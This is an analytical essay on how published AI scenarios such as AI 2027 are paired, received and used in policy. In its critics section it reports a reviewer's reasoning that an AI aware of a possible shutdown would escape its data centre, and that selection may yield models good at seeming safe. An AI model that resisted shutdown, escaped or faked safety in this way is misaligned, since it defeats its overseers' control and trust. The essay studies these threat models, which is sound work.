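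In a further study, 393 people each read one of four statements about economics on which a panel of prominent American economists had voted. The panel had largely agreed on two of them. For instance, 93 per cent thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. The panel was split on the other two. On one of these, about the minimum wage, 38 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. All the participants saw the percentages, and about half also read a short comment from an economist on each side.

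The comments made the economists seem less united, mainly on the statements where they were nearly unanimous. Readers of the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on those statements to guide government policy. The order of the comments also affected this judgement. The average rating was 3.25 out of 5 when the supporter's comment came first and 2.87 when the opponent's did.

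Koehler offers several explanations without testing them against one another. People may give a comment too much weight even when they know somebody picked it for being unusual. In an earlier experiment, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard thought worse of prison guards, even though they knew he was unusually cruel. Seeing two sides may also lead people to divide opinion into two camps and move their estimates towards an even split. Or the disagreement may make the whole subject feel uncertain.

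In *When fairness is flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments about climate change. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), participants saw a statement from a climate change denier, either alone or with a climate scientist's argument. In both cases, participants came to underestimate how much experts agree, whether or not the denier had any expertise. Rapp says in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder* (2022) that some people prefer the more soothing side when presented with two.

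### Can a statement of the evidence repair the damage?

In experiments by Imundo and Rapp, participants who went on to read a statement about the broad agreement among experts showed no loss of belief in the consensus, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientists' view.

Koehler's participants had even more precise information and were still misled, but the two results are compatible. Koehler had no group that read the comments without the figures, so the figures may have prevented most of the harm. A table of percentages may also be less persuasive than a plain statement that nearly all experts agree. In *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016), telling readers how experts were divided removed some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims had created.

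The method used to correct false balance seems to matter. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people a television discussion about vaccination in three experiments. They found no evidence that having more defenders of the science than deniers on the panel helped. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand did help, at least among highly educated people such as university students.

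Balance doesn't always mislead. *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?* describes survey experiments from shortly before and after the 2020 American presidential election, in which falsely balanced reports had little effect on people's beliefs about voter fraud. Many people had probably made up their minds by then. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, found that balanced coverage lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change, especially among supporters of free markets. So readers' existing politics can strengthen or weaken the effect.

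### Two experts are not two futures

These experiments all involved people who contradicted one another about a single question, and none used scenarios. If a carbon tax is cheaper than fuel economy rules, an economist who denies it is wrong. But both endings of *AI 2027* could be right, because one follows a vote to continue and the other follows a vote to slow down. An expert could accept both, one or neither, so it would make no sense to ask what share of experts support each ending.

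The comparison works better for a circumstance pair. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" pair, the large training run either succeeds or fails. Experts could think one result much more likely than the other, and a reader who saw two endings of similar length might not realise it.

About 97 per cent of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, but specialists are much more divided about whether advanced AI would escape human control. Pairing two contrasting AI futures may therefore represent expert opinion more accurately than pairing a climate scientist with a denier does.

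Two of Koehler's explanations could still apply. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the best route to survival. A reader who knows this may not discount the ending, just as people failed to discount the prison guard. Readers who see two endings may also lean towards treating them as equally likely. But the students who forecast phone and tablet sales focused on one scenario in each pair and neglected the other, so readers of an AI pair could instead give one ending too much weight. Researchers would need to ask these readers for their estimates to find out which mistake is more common.

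### Critics of the hopeful ending and critics of the grim one

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the clearest case against giving the two endings equal weight. MIRI is an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, but the review gives only its author's views. The reviewer calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and the slowdown ending "an exercise in hope", which is worth writing as long as it is labelled as one.

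The reviewer gives several reasons. Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, so it would know that a committee might shut it down, and would escape from its data centre or prepare some other defence. The American and Chinese leaders would probably think of misalignment as a supervision problem, because they are used to managing people. If one country stopped to repair its models, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, some developers would move elsewhere and carry on. The repair could also fail without anyone noticing, because people who keep choosing systems that seem safe may end up with systems that are good at seeming safe.

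The race ending has critics too. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* accepts that AI will soon write software very well but finds the politicians unbelievable. The American committee in the story is jubilant at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. The reviewer calls this "extremely unrealistic", because great powers fear anything that threatens to upset nuclear deterrence, even in their own favour. In the reviewer's view, each side would want to check the capabilities of the other's systems and have its own checked. The reviewer would be more worried by a story in which everyone behaved defensibly and things still went wrong.

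One reader of the review replied to that objection that two cautious governments could still misunderstand each other. The review also mentions that the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the 1940s for threatening or even starting a war before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. Intelligent people can therefore persuade themselves to support such a policy, although no government followed Russell's advice.

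The MIRI reviewer thinks *AI 2027* portrays leaders as too sensible, and the Inference reviewer thinks it portrays them as too reckless. Either reviewer may be right, so the truth need not lie halfway between them. But their disagreement shows that balancing the two endings isn't obviously misleading in the way that balancing climate scientists against deniers was.

### Does equal length mean equal likelihood?

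An author accused of false balance can reply that the length of an ending does not indicate how likely it is. A doctor might spend two minutes on the usual result of an operation and ten on a rare complication, because the patient needs to know what to do if it happens. Similarly, an unlikely route to safety may need more pages than a likely route to disaster. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their story as "one of many possible futures", and they never presented the endings as equally likely. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios in July 2026 that the world was "currently on track for this really scary status quo".

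The reply is logically sound, but readers have to get their idea of the odds from somewhere. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* argues that when a subject needs specialist knowledge, the amount of attention each side receives may be the only evidence a lay audience has of its support. Such an audience can reason well and still reach a false conclusion. Because this error is predictable, the news organisation can fairly be blamed for it.

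The same argument applies to scenario writers, though less strongly, because everyone knows that a story about 2030 is partly invented. An author who thinks one ending is less likely can fix this by saying so in a sentence and adding who disagrees and why. The experiments on climate and vaccination suggest warning readers before the endings and repeating the point afterwards. A footnote is too easy to miss, as happened with the median dates in *AI 2027*.

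For a choice pair, giving the odds of each outcome after each option would also show where the critics differ. MIRI's reviewer and Vitalik Buterin (discussed below) both think the committee's vote matters less than *AI 2027* suggests. The reviewer expects catastrophe even after a vote to slow down, while Buterin doubts that a vote to continue would have to end in extinction.

### When the shared milestone is the disputed part

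In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, through people and institutions that remain in charge. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. A new AI model can improve in months, but a hospital still has to find out where the model fails, retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of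 AI with many of the methods they use for other powerful machinery, such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict the technology to a few trusted companies.

Neither ending of *AI 2027* resembles the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Both endings share the same milestones, so they leave out the views of people who reject those milestones. A reader who finishes both may think the experts are arguing over whether to slow down when superintelligence is close, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a moment will come.

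The two camps later compared their positions in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Both agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. A large part of their dispute was therefore about whether and when strong AGI would arrive, which both endings of *AI 2027* take as given.

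They also agreed on some policies. Both wanted AI companies to be more open about what they were building, and governments to become better at following it. Both thought that nobody had solved alignment and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. Support from people with very different expectations makes these measures good candidates for robust actions, though it doesn't prove that they would work. Nobody could have drawn up such a list from the two endings of *AI 2027*, because neither shows what is worth doing if AI advances slowly.

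### A disagreement that has moved

In the spring of 2025, much of the argument was about when AI would outdo the best human programmers. *AI 2027* put this in March 2027. The review in Inference Magazine gave a range of 2027 to 2035. The MIRI reviewer expected events to run slightly later than in *AI 2027*, and noted that two forecasting websites both had a median of 2031 for AGI and a most likely date around the end of 2027.

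A dispute about bottlenecks in AI research lay behind these dates. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer make AI research five times faster. The Inference reviewer replied that AI laboratories are short of computing power for experiments, not programmers. An idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one, so researchers have to test it at many sizes, and some tests take weeks. If a company gains thousands of programmers but no more chips, it will mostly have more experiments waiting to run. The reviewer therefore expected research to speed up by between 20 per cent and three times.

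By November 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. That is far above the bottom of the reviewer's range but well below five, so the most cautious view of how AI would affect AI research now looks mistaken.

Opinion still varies widely, but the disagreement is now mainly about a later step. The AI Futures Project and Christiano think AI could surpass or overpower humans within about a year, while Tadepalli doubts that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence so quickly. These people follow the subject closely and write about it, and their views may not be typical of researchers in general.

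*AI 2027* does not show this disagreement. A pair of scenarios that did would describe the same events until AI research is automated, then differ on what the automated research achieves. Superintelligence would follow within months in one scenario and take a decade in the other.

Both endings also make the disputed assumption that one American company is clearly ahead. The MIRI reviewer expected several American companies to stay close and thought China might catch up or even lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that many people shared the reviewer's doubts about China, including the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, and promised a longer defence of their view. A close race among many companies would give a single committee much less power over the outcome, whichever way it voted.

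### What if defences improve as well?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that AI gains enormous powers by 2030, but objects that in *AI 2027* only the leading AI gets to use them. In the race ending, doctors can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet in mid-2030 people are about as easy to kill with a virus as they are today.

Buterin's main example is the biological attack. He estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps could cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter. Tests that tell people at once that they are infected could cut it to a third of what remained, and even a modest boost to the immune system could reduce it by another factor of 1.5. Together these give

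4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

If each carrier of a virus would otherwise infect 15 people, each would now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. Sensors that read the genetic code of unfamiliar viruses in the air would also make it hard to secretly infect most of the world, as the AI does in the story.

He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. An attacker with a superintelligent bug-finder can break into almost anything, but if software companies have one too, they can find the bugs before releasing their products. A politician facing a brilliantly persuasive AI could have a slightly less brilliant one point out its tricks. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack that had a good chance of failing even partly.

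Buterin's plan depends on conditions that the race ending rules out. He says that local authorities would need to run their own physical security and that the leading AI must not be able to hack every defence or control all information. In the race ending, the two leading AI systems have already merged, officials rely on AI advice, and it is doubtful whether any comparable AI remains on the human side. Buterin also accepts that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline. The MIRI reviewer's version of the race ending has no biological attack. Instead, AI systems have persuaded most people to welcome them by 2028, and those who object keep quiet.

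Even so, Buterin has identified a future that lies outside both endings, in which several powerful AI systems exist and none can easily destroy everyone else. It leads to different advice. If defence is hopeless, the main task is to make sure the first superintelligence is a good one, and perhaps to keep its rivals weak. But if defence can work, concentrating power in one project is itself dangerous, and it is worth spreading AI widely enough for others to protect themselves. Buterin still wants to slow superintelligence down, because defences take time to build. He agrees on this with the people who support the committee's vote to slow down, but he would use the time differently.

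Buterin calls his own arguments speculative and warns against acting as if they were nearly certain. He makes the same point about *AI 2027*.

### Two scenarios, three or more?

If two scenarios leave out so much, the obvious remedy is to write more. Planners have argued for decades about how many to write, relying mostly on experience.

A common worry about presenting two scenarios is that readers will take one as the good future and the other as the bad one, whatever the author intended. Two critics of *AI 2027* read it in roughly this way. The Inference reviewer labels the endings "bad" and "better". Buterin describes the slowdown ending as utopia from an American perspective, though one of *AI 2027*'s co-authors has called it oligarchy. These are only two readers, and almost any ending would look good compared with the other one, in which humanity goes extinct.

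The other worry is that readers will give each scenario half the probability. Some experimental evidence supports this, though it doesn't come from scenario planning. Koehler cites work by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), who found that people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they have in mind. With two categories, this pulls their estimates towards 50 per cent.

A common warning about using three scenarios is that people will take the middle one as the forecast. Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Shell after Wack, advised planners in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) to beware of ending up with three, because people new to the method would treat one as the most likely and forget the others. His advice came from practice rather than an experiment. Marketing research offers some indirect support. In 1989 Itamar Simonson showed that shoppers are more likely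 to choose a product when it is the compromise between two extremes, although choosing a product is a different task from judging what will happen.

The effect would also depend on whether the scenarios had a natural order. The appliedAI Institute's three projections run from slow progress to fast, and the institute rated the middle one at 50 per cent and the fastest at 45 per cent. A reader who took the middle projection for the forecast would roughly follow the institute but could badly underrate the fastest. An AI takeover, a seizure of power by a few people and a long plateau have no natural order, so a reader of those three scenarios would have no middle one to choose.

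Schwartz thought scenarios blur together once there are more than four. Wack's managers in France could not act even on four, though partly because the strategies conflicted. The Centre for Future Generations gives readers five scenarios and ten endings. A reader who remembers only the two most vivid endings has in effect chosen a pair, without the care an author would take.

The number of scenarios people can use depends on what they do with them. Mengesha and colleagues could use almost thirty because their raters assessed them one at a time. A minister couldn't keep thirty scenarios in mind during a meeting, but could read a table showing which measures help in most of them.

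Adding scenarios doesn't solve the problem of weight, because the mix still implies odds. If officials gave equal weight to the five scenarios in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, they would put a 40 per cent chance on slower progress, 40 per cent on the present pace and 20 per cent on acceleration, odds that the Government Office for Science never offered. Equal weights on the appliedAI Institute's three projections would give a stall in progress a 33 per cent chance, but the institute gave it 5 per cent.

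The choice of what to vary may matter more than the number of scenarios. An official would learn more about the dispute of late 2026 from two scenarios that differ over whether AI research speeds up everything else than from five that all assume it does. But an official who has to decide how to respond once that speed-up has happened would learn more from two endings like those of *AI 2027*.

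## What have published AI scenarios done to real decisions?

Published AI scenarios have attracted plenty of attention, and at least one probably changed people's decisions within a day, but it is much harder to show that any of them improved a decision. A scenario gets attention when people read and discuss it. It is used when somebody tests a plan against it or acts differently because of it. It improves a decision when somebody acts better than they would have without it. A scenario can reach millions of readers without changing any decisions, or it can change many decisions for the worse.

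### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a memo called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The firm developed the idea with Alap Shah and wrote the memo as if it were June 2028 and the crisis had already happened.

In the story, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies put the money they save on wages into more AI, which lets them lay off more people. The memo's term for the result is "Ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of computing power but never reaches ordinary consumers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Well-paid people lose their salaries and default on their mortgages. Software companies that borrowed heavily also default because their customers can now build their own software. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2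 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 per cent.

The memo also named real companies. For example, it described programmers using AI to launch dozens of rivals to the food delivery company DoorDash within weeks, and winning over its drivers by giving them 90 to 95 per cent of the delivery fee.

OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the memo's preface, which calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and says its sole purpose was to model a possibility few people had explored. The memo gave readers no hopeful version for comparison.

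On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.04 per cent, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a narrower index, fell 1.66 per cent. Some companies named in the memo fell much further. Towfighi reported in *Dow tumbles more than 800 points* that American Express fell 7.2 per cent, DoorDash 6.6 per cent and the private equity firm KKR 8.89 per cent.

But a lot else had happened. Over the weekend President Trump had raised a new tariff on imports from 10 to 15 per cent. IBM's shares fell 13.15 per cent after Anthropic published a post about using Claude to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), the Associated Press's market report for the day, blamed tariffs and fears about AI and didn't mention Citrini. Software shares had also been falling for months. *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (Westbrook,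 2026) reported that they had lost 24 per cent since the start of the year.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that Citrini's memo "may have played a role" in the market dip. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The best evidence is that shares in the companies the memo named fell, but Citrini had picked companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and investors were already selling shares in such companies. A better test would compare the named companies with equally vulnerable ones that the memo left out.

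### Selling without believing

A fall in share prices doesn't show that investors expected the crisis. One fund manager said of the memo to Westbrook, "I would take it seriously, not literally." If the memo caused all of Monday's fall in the S&P 500, and investors were weighing a 38 per cent crash against no change, they needed to raise the chance of the crash by only 2.7 percentage points, because 0.027 × 38 per cent is about 1.03 per cent.

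Investors may have sold without changing their minds about AI. In *The week the AI scare turned real*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, compared the sell-off to a bank run started by unfounded rumours. A depositor who knows that the bank is sound may still withdraw their money, because the bank could fail if everyone else does. Similarly, an investor who thought the memo was nonsense could have sold DoorDash shares on Monday morning because they expected other people to read it and sell.

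The memo therefore received enormous attention, and some investors probably used it in deciding to sell shares. To judge whether it improved their decisions, we would need to know who sold, at what price, and what they did with the money. Later opinions about the sell-off are divided. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the broader flight from software shares "a misguided panic" and counted IBM among the companies thriving with AI. In September, Citrini (2026), in *Agentic Reality*, said that the market was starting to move in the way it had imagined, now that Meta had released an AI agent for ordinary consumers. But it also said that the card companies would probably not be the losers after all, so anyone who sold American Express because of the memo's reasoning had acted on a claim that Citrini gave up within seven months.

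Citrini warned readers that it would be right about a few things and "almost certainly wrong about more", and later complained that they had ignored the warning. The disclaimer did little to stop people from treating the story as a forecast, and the same happened with the year in the title of *AI 2027*.

The memo may have helped by making others state their assumptions. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs still considered gradual adoption most likely, but conceded that AI's effects could arrive sooner than its forecasts, which assume a ten-year adoption cycle, had implied. A client who hadn't known about that assumption could now ask what would happen if adoption took three years instead.

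### Citadel's rebuttal

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied on the Tuesday with *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), which began with current data. Unemployment was 4.28 per cent, advertised jobs for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year, and the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable. These figures are good evidence that the crisis had not begun, but weaker evidence about 2028, because the story depends on AI agents becoming much better and more widely used than they were in February 2026.

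Flight also argued that companies might not adopt AI quickly even if it improved itself quickly. New technologies usually spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power. If demand raised the price of computing until AI cost more than a person for some task, companies would keep the person.

The third argument was that if the economy produces more, somebody must be buying the extra output, whether consumers, companies, the government or foreigners. AI that makes things more cheaply lowers prices, which leaves consumers with more to spend, or raises profits, which owners can spend or invest. Demand would collapse only if wages fell and nothing else rose to replace them.

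This is a strong objection to the claim that output could grow while total spending collapses, but it doesn't show that workers would be fine. Lichtenberg describes a partial defence of the memo, based on the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. AI could also raise output while wages stagnate, without any crash.

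Krugman also rejected the memo's economics, but conceded one way AI could cause a recession. The people and companies it hurt might be so deep in debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence for that. The memo uses mortgage and loan defaults to explain how it could happen, so the disagreement is largely about how much debt the losers would have and how quickly they could find other income.

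Flight ended by listing what the crisis would require: much faster adoption, the replacement of nearly all labour, no response from government, little new investment and no limit on computing power. Even readers who disagree with him can use several of these conditions as signposts. If daily use of AI at work began to rise steeply, for instance, the memo would deserve more attention than it did in February.

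Two days after the rebuttal, the payments company Block announced it was cutting 40 per cent of its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI. Block's shares rose nearly 14 per cent the next day. Many people took this as a sign that the story was coming true, but Block is only one company, and a chief executive explaining large job cuts may prefer to cite AI rather than overhiring.

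### A hopeful twin by another author

The investor Michael Bloch wrote a companion piece, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (2026), with the same format and starting point but the opposite ending. In his scenario, unemployment is 3.1 per cent in June 2028 and the S&P 500 has passed 12,000.

The stories begin with many of the same problems. Software companies lose customers, the software firm Zendesk gets into trouble with its lenders, and unemployment reaches 5.8 per cent in February 2027. The stories differ in what happens next to the workers and the savings. In Bloch's version, many of the people who lost their jobs start companies because AI has made it so cheap to do so. AI agents also find cheaper insurance, tax advice and travel, which saves a typical household $4,000 to $7,000 a year. Bad software loans come to $80–100 billion, only 3 to 4 per cent of the $2.5 trillion in private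 lending, so lenders can absorb the loss.

The memo and its companion form an unplanned scenario pair. AI is about equally capable in both, and the endings differ because the economy responds differently. For an investor, this is a circumstance pair. An official might read it as a choice pair, but in Bloch's story unemployment starts falling before Congress has done much more than form a committee. An official who believed this ending would see little reason to prepare for mass unemployment.

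In *Contra Citrini7*, Loeber gave the memo "some small probability" of coming true and argued that a better future was much more likely. Bloch's story shows that the same premise can lead to a hopeful conclusion, but he gave no odds, so it doesn't show which conclusion deserves more weight.

We can't know from this case whether investors would have reacted differently if Citrini had published a hopeful ending itself, because everyone saw the memo under the same conditions. A second ending might have reminded readers that the first was only one possibility. But students who read paired scenarios about phones and tablets tended to believe whichever one matched the latest movement on the graph. Investors who had just watched software shares fall for months might likewise have believed the pessimistic ending and ignored the hopeful one. And if the sell-off worked something like a bank run, a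 hopeful ending would have reassured investors only if they thought other investors found it convincing. Researchers could get better evidence by randomly giving professional investors one ending or both, then asking what they would sell.

### Readers in government

JD Vance, the American vice president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. The interviewer, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, had also interviewed Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on if America paused. The committee in *AI 2027* has the same worry when it votes on Agent-4.

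Two months later the administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. The title could suggest that Vance had learned nothing from the race ending in *AI 2027*, though the plan also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Neither fact shows that *AI 2027* made a difference, because the administration already favoured rapid development and Vance may have held the same view before reading the scenario. His remarks are evidence that a very senior official paid attention to it, but not that he used it.

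*AI 2027* has also reached people who advise governments. Sarma and colleagues cite it in a RAND report written mainly for American policymakers, and they thank Kokotajlo for his comments. They also thank Narayanan, who disagrees with Kokotajlo and expects AI to be a normal technology.

Some readers responded by writing their own scenarios. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* accepts most of the technical assumptions in *AI 2027* but changes the politics, beginning with a trade war and falling share prices in 2025. Despite the title, its author calls the result "in many ways quite horrific". This is a modest sign that the original pair of scenarios helped someone think of a future it had left out.

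*AI 2040: Plan A* appeared in July 2026, so it has had much less time to influence anyone. Axios covered it, but that shows only that it got attention. If governments followed the plan, this would be fairly easy to recognise because its early steps are so specific. American and Chinese officials would negotiate over joint control of new AI chips and start tracing the existing ones. Even so, they might have thought of inspecting chips without reading the plan.

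The clearest official statement that AI scenarios have been used comes from the British Government Office for Science. It says that departments across government have used its earlier AI scenarios to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI, and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". Stress-testing a policy means asking how it would perform in each scenario and what officials would have to change for it to succeed there.

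This is real use, but the claim comes from the office that produced the scenarios, and the office doesn't identify a policy that officials changed as a result. A department might run a workshop, find that its policy fails in "Take-Off", and keep the policy because ministers have already announced it.

The office hopes that the 2026 set will become a shared baseline for the whole government. That could stop one department from planning for slow progress while another plans for mass unemployment. But every department would also share any gap in the scenarios. For example, very rapid progress doesn't turn out well in any of the five, so no department would practise for that outcome. The office partly guards against this by encouraging policy teams to write more specific versions for their own areas.

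An evaluation would need a record of each policy before and after the workshop, and the officials' reasons for any change. It could also compare departments that used the scenarios with similar ones that did not, though departments that volunteer may already be better at planning.

### When a pair argues for a policy

Anthropic wrote *2028* to argue for AI exports, tighter chip controls and action against copying, and its hopeful scenario includes all three. It has substantial reasons. Dictators have always depended on people to watch and punish other people, and the company fears that AI will remove that limit. It also expects an AI lead to bring a military one, and thinks a close race would make companies and governments less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company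 DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

Anthropic also argues for acting soon. A company with more computing power can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use its best models to help build the next ones, so a lead in chips should grow into a larger lead in AI. If that is right, a control the government imposes in 2026 will achieve more than the same control in 2028.

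The political scientist Jeff Ding disputes much of this. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from his newsletter ChinAI, he lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded, including "There are only two scenarios."

Ding's main objection is that having a good model is very different from putting it to use. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability within weeks. His research on electricity found that it took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than America, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He thinks China could nearly match American models and still fall behind in using them.

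The case for chip controls depends partly on how soon AI transforms the balance of power. The controls slow China down now, but may also encourage it to build an independent chip industry. If the transformation happens by 2028, the delay could be worth it. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build the industry, and America may have given up its influence over Chinese chip supplies for little benefit.

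Ding also mocks the date. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an earlier pair of scenarios in which transformative AI arrived in 2026 or 2027. A reader of the newsletter replied that Ding was not taking the possibility of very rapid progress seriously. METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before supports the reader on this point, but it doesn't bear on Ding's argument about adoption.

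### How to leave only one road to the good ending

Suppose a property developer uses the two stories about the factory town to argue that the council should buy the site. In one, the council buys it for a college, and in the other, the council lets the town decline. Both stories are plausible, and together they make buying the site look necessary. But the developer has left out the possibilities that the council buys the site and can't find a college to take it, or that the town recovers without the purchase because commuters move in.

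An author can do the same with any policy by writing one story in which it succeeds and another in which its absence leads to disaster. Anthropic's pair leaves out a future in which America tightens its controls and China responds by building its own chips sooner, or one in which America does little but China adopts AI too slowly to benefit from its nearly equal models. Anthropic discusses the first possibility elsewhere in the paper and says there is little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will catch up. A reader who remembers only the two scenarios will miss that argument and so can't question it.

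An author can also make a policy look better by adding other good outcomes to the hopeful scenario. Anthropic's hopeful scenario combines tighter chip controls with record American economic growth, better defences against hackers and more cooperation from Beijing. Some of these outcomes might happen without the controls. The controls might even prevent the cooperation, since Ding expects them to make working together on safety harder. The scenario includes little about the policy's costs, so the reader has little to weigh against its benefits.

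The policy could still be right. A government could check such a pair by asking its author to write the two missing stories and estimate how likely each of the four is. If the policy still looks good after that, the case for it is stronger than it was with the original pair alone.

It would be difficult to credit Anthropic's scenarios, published in May 2026, with any new law against copying models, because the paper supported policies that were already under way. The White House had issued a memo on the subject, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill. Two weeks after the paper appeared, Ding wrote that he had expected it to provoke more debate, and suggested that many of the people best able to criticise it worked for Anthropic or hoped to. He offers no evidence about their motives, but his complaint suggests that the paper was getting less scrutiny than such an important proposal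 deserved.

### Stories that change their own ending

Scenarios can affect the events they describe, which is called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues discuss this effect in forecasts. Predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon attracts money and talented people, which may bring it closer, while predicting that it is far away may discourage investment and delay it.

Sarma and colleagues' main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Once the industry accepted it, companies planned their research around it and expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues point out that this can be useful, because a shared expectation helps people coordinate. If AI companies and governments expected the same milestone in the same year, they could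 have safety research and regulations ready for it.

A grim scenario can make the outcome it describes more or less likely. If the Citrini memo frightened investors into rewarding companies that cut staff, as they rewarded Block, other chief executives might cut staff too, bringing the crisis closer. The crisis would become less likely if the memo frightened Congress into supporting people who lose their jobs. *AI 2027* could persuade an American president to slow down, or to race harder because China is only a few months behind in the story. Chinese officials can also read Anthropic's paper, and its hopeful half gives them a good reason to build their own chips faster.

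Reflexivity makes it hard to judge a warning by what happens afterwards. Suppose a published scenario is equally likely to be a false alarm or a sound warning. If it is a false alarm, the chance of disaster is 2 per cent whatever anyone does. If it is sound, the chance is 30 per cent when governments ignore it and 10 per cent when they act. Now suppose that no disaster happens. The chance that the scenario was a false alarm becomes:

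- if governments ignored it: 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.70) ≈ 58 per cent
- if governments acted on it: 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 52 per cent

We started at 50 per cent, so if governments act and the outcome is good, we learn almost nothing about whether they needed to act. Even if the warning had cut the risk by two-thirds, people could still reasonably dismiss it as scaremongering. A disaster would be evidence for the warning, but it would not show that acting on it was useless, because the risk might have been three times higher without the action.

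A hopeful scenario has the same problem in reverse, because it can come true without showing that the policy it favors was the cause. If America tightened its chip controls and led by 18 months in 2028, Anthropic could say its policy had worked, while Ding could say America would have led anyway.

Some parts of a scenario are easier to score because its readers have little influence over them. Lifland and Kokotajlo could compare the first year of *AI 2027* with real progress partly because one story was unlikely to change the speed of the whole industry in a few months. Readers are more likely to affect later events, especially a government decision that the authors hope to influence.

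Decisions can also be scored without waiting for the future. If officials recorded each policy before and after a workshop, outside reviewers who were not told which version came first could judge which was better prepared for a range of futures, including some the workshop did not cover.
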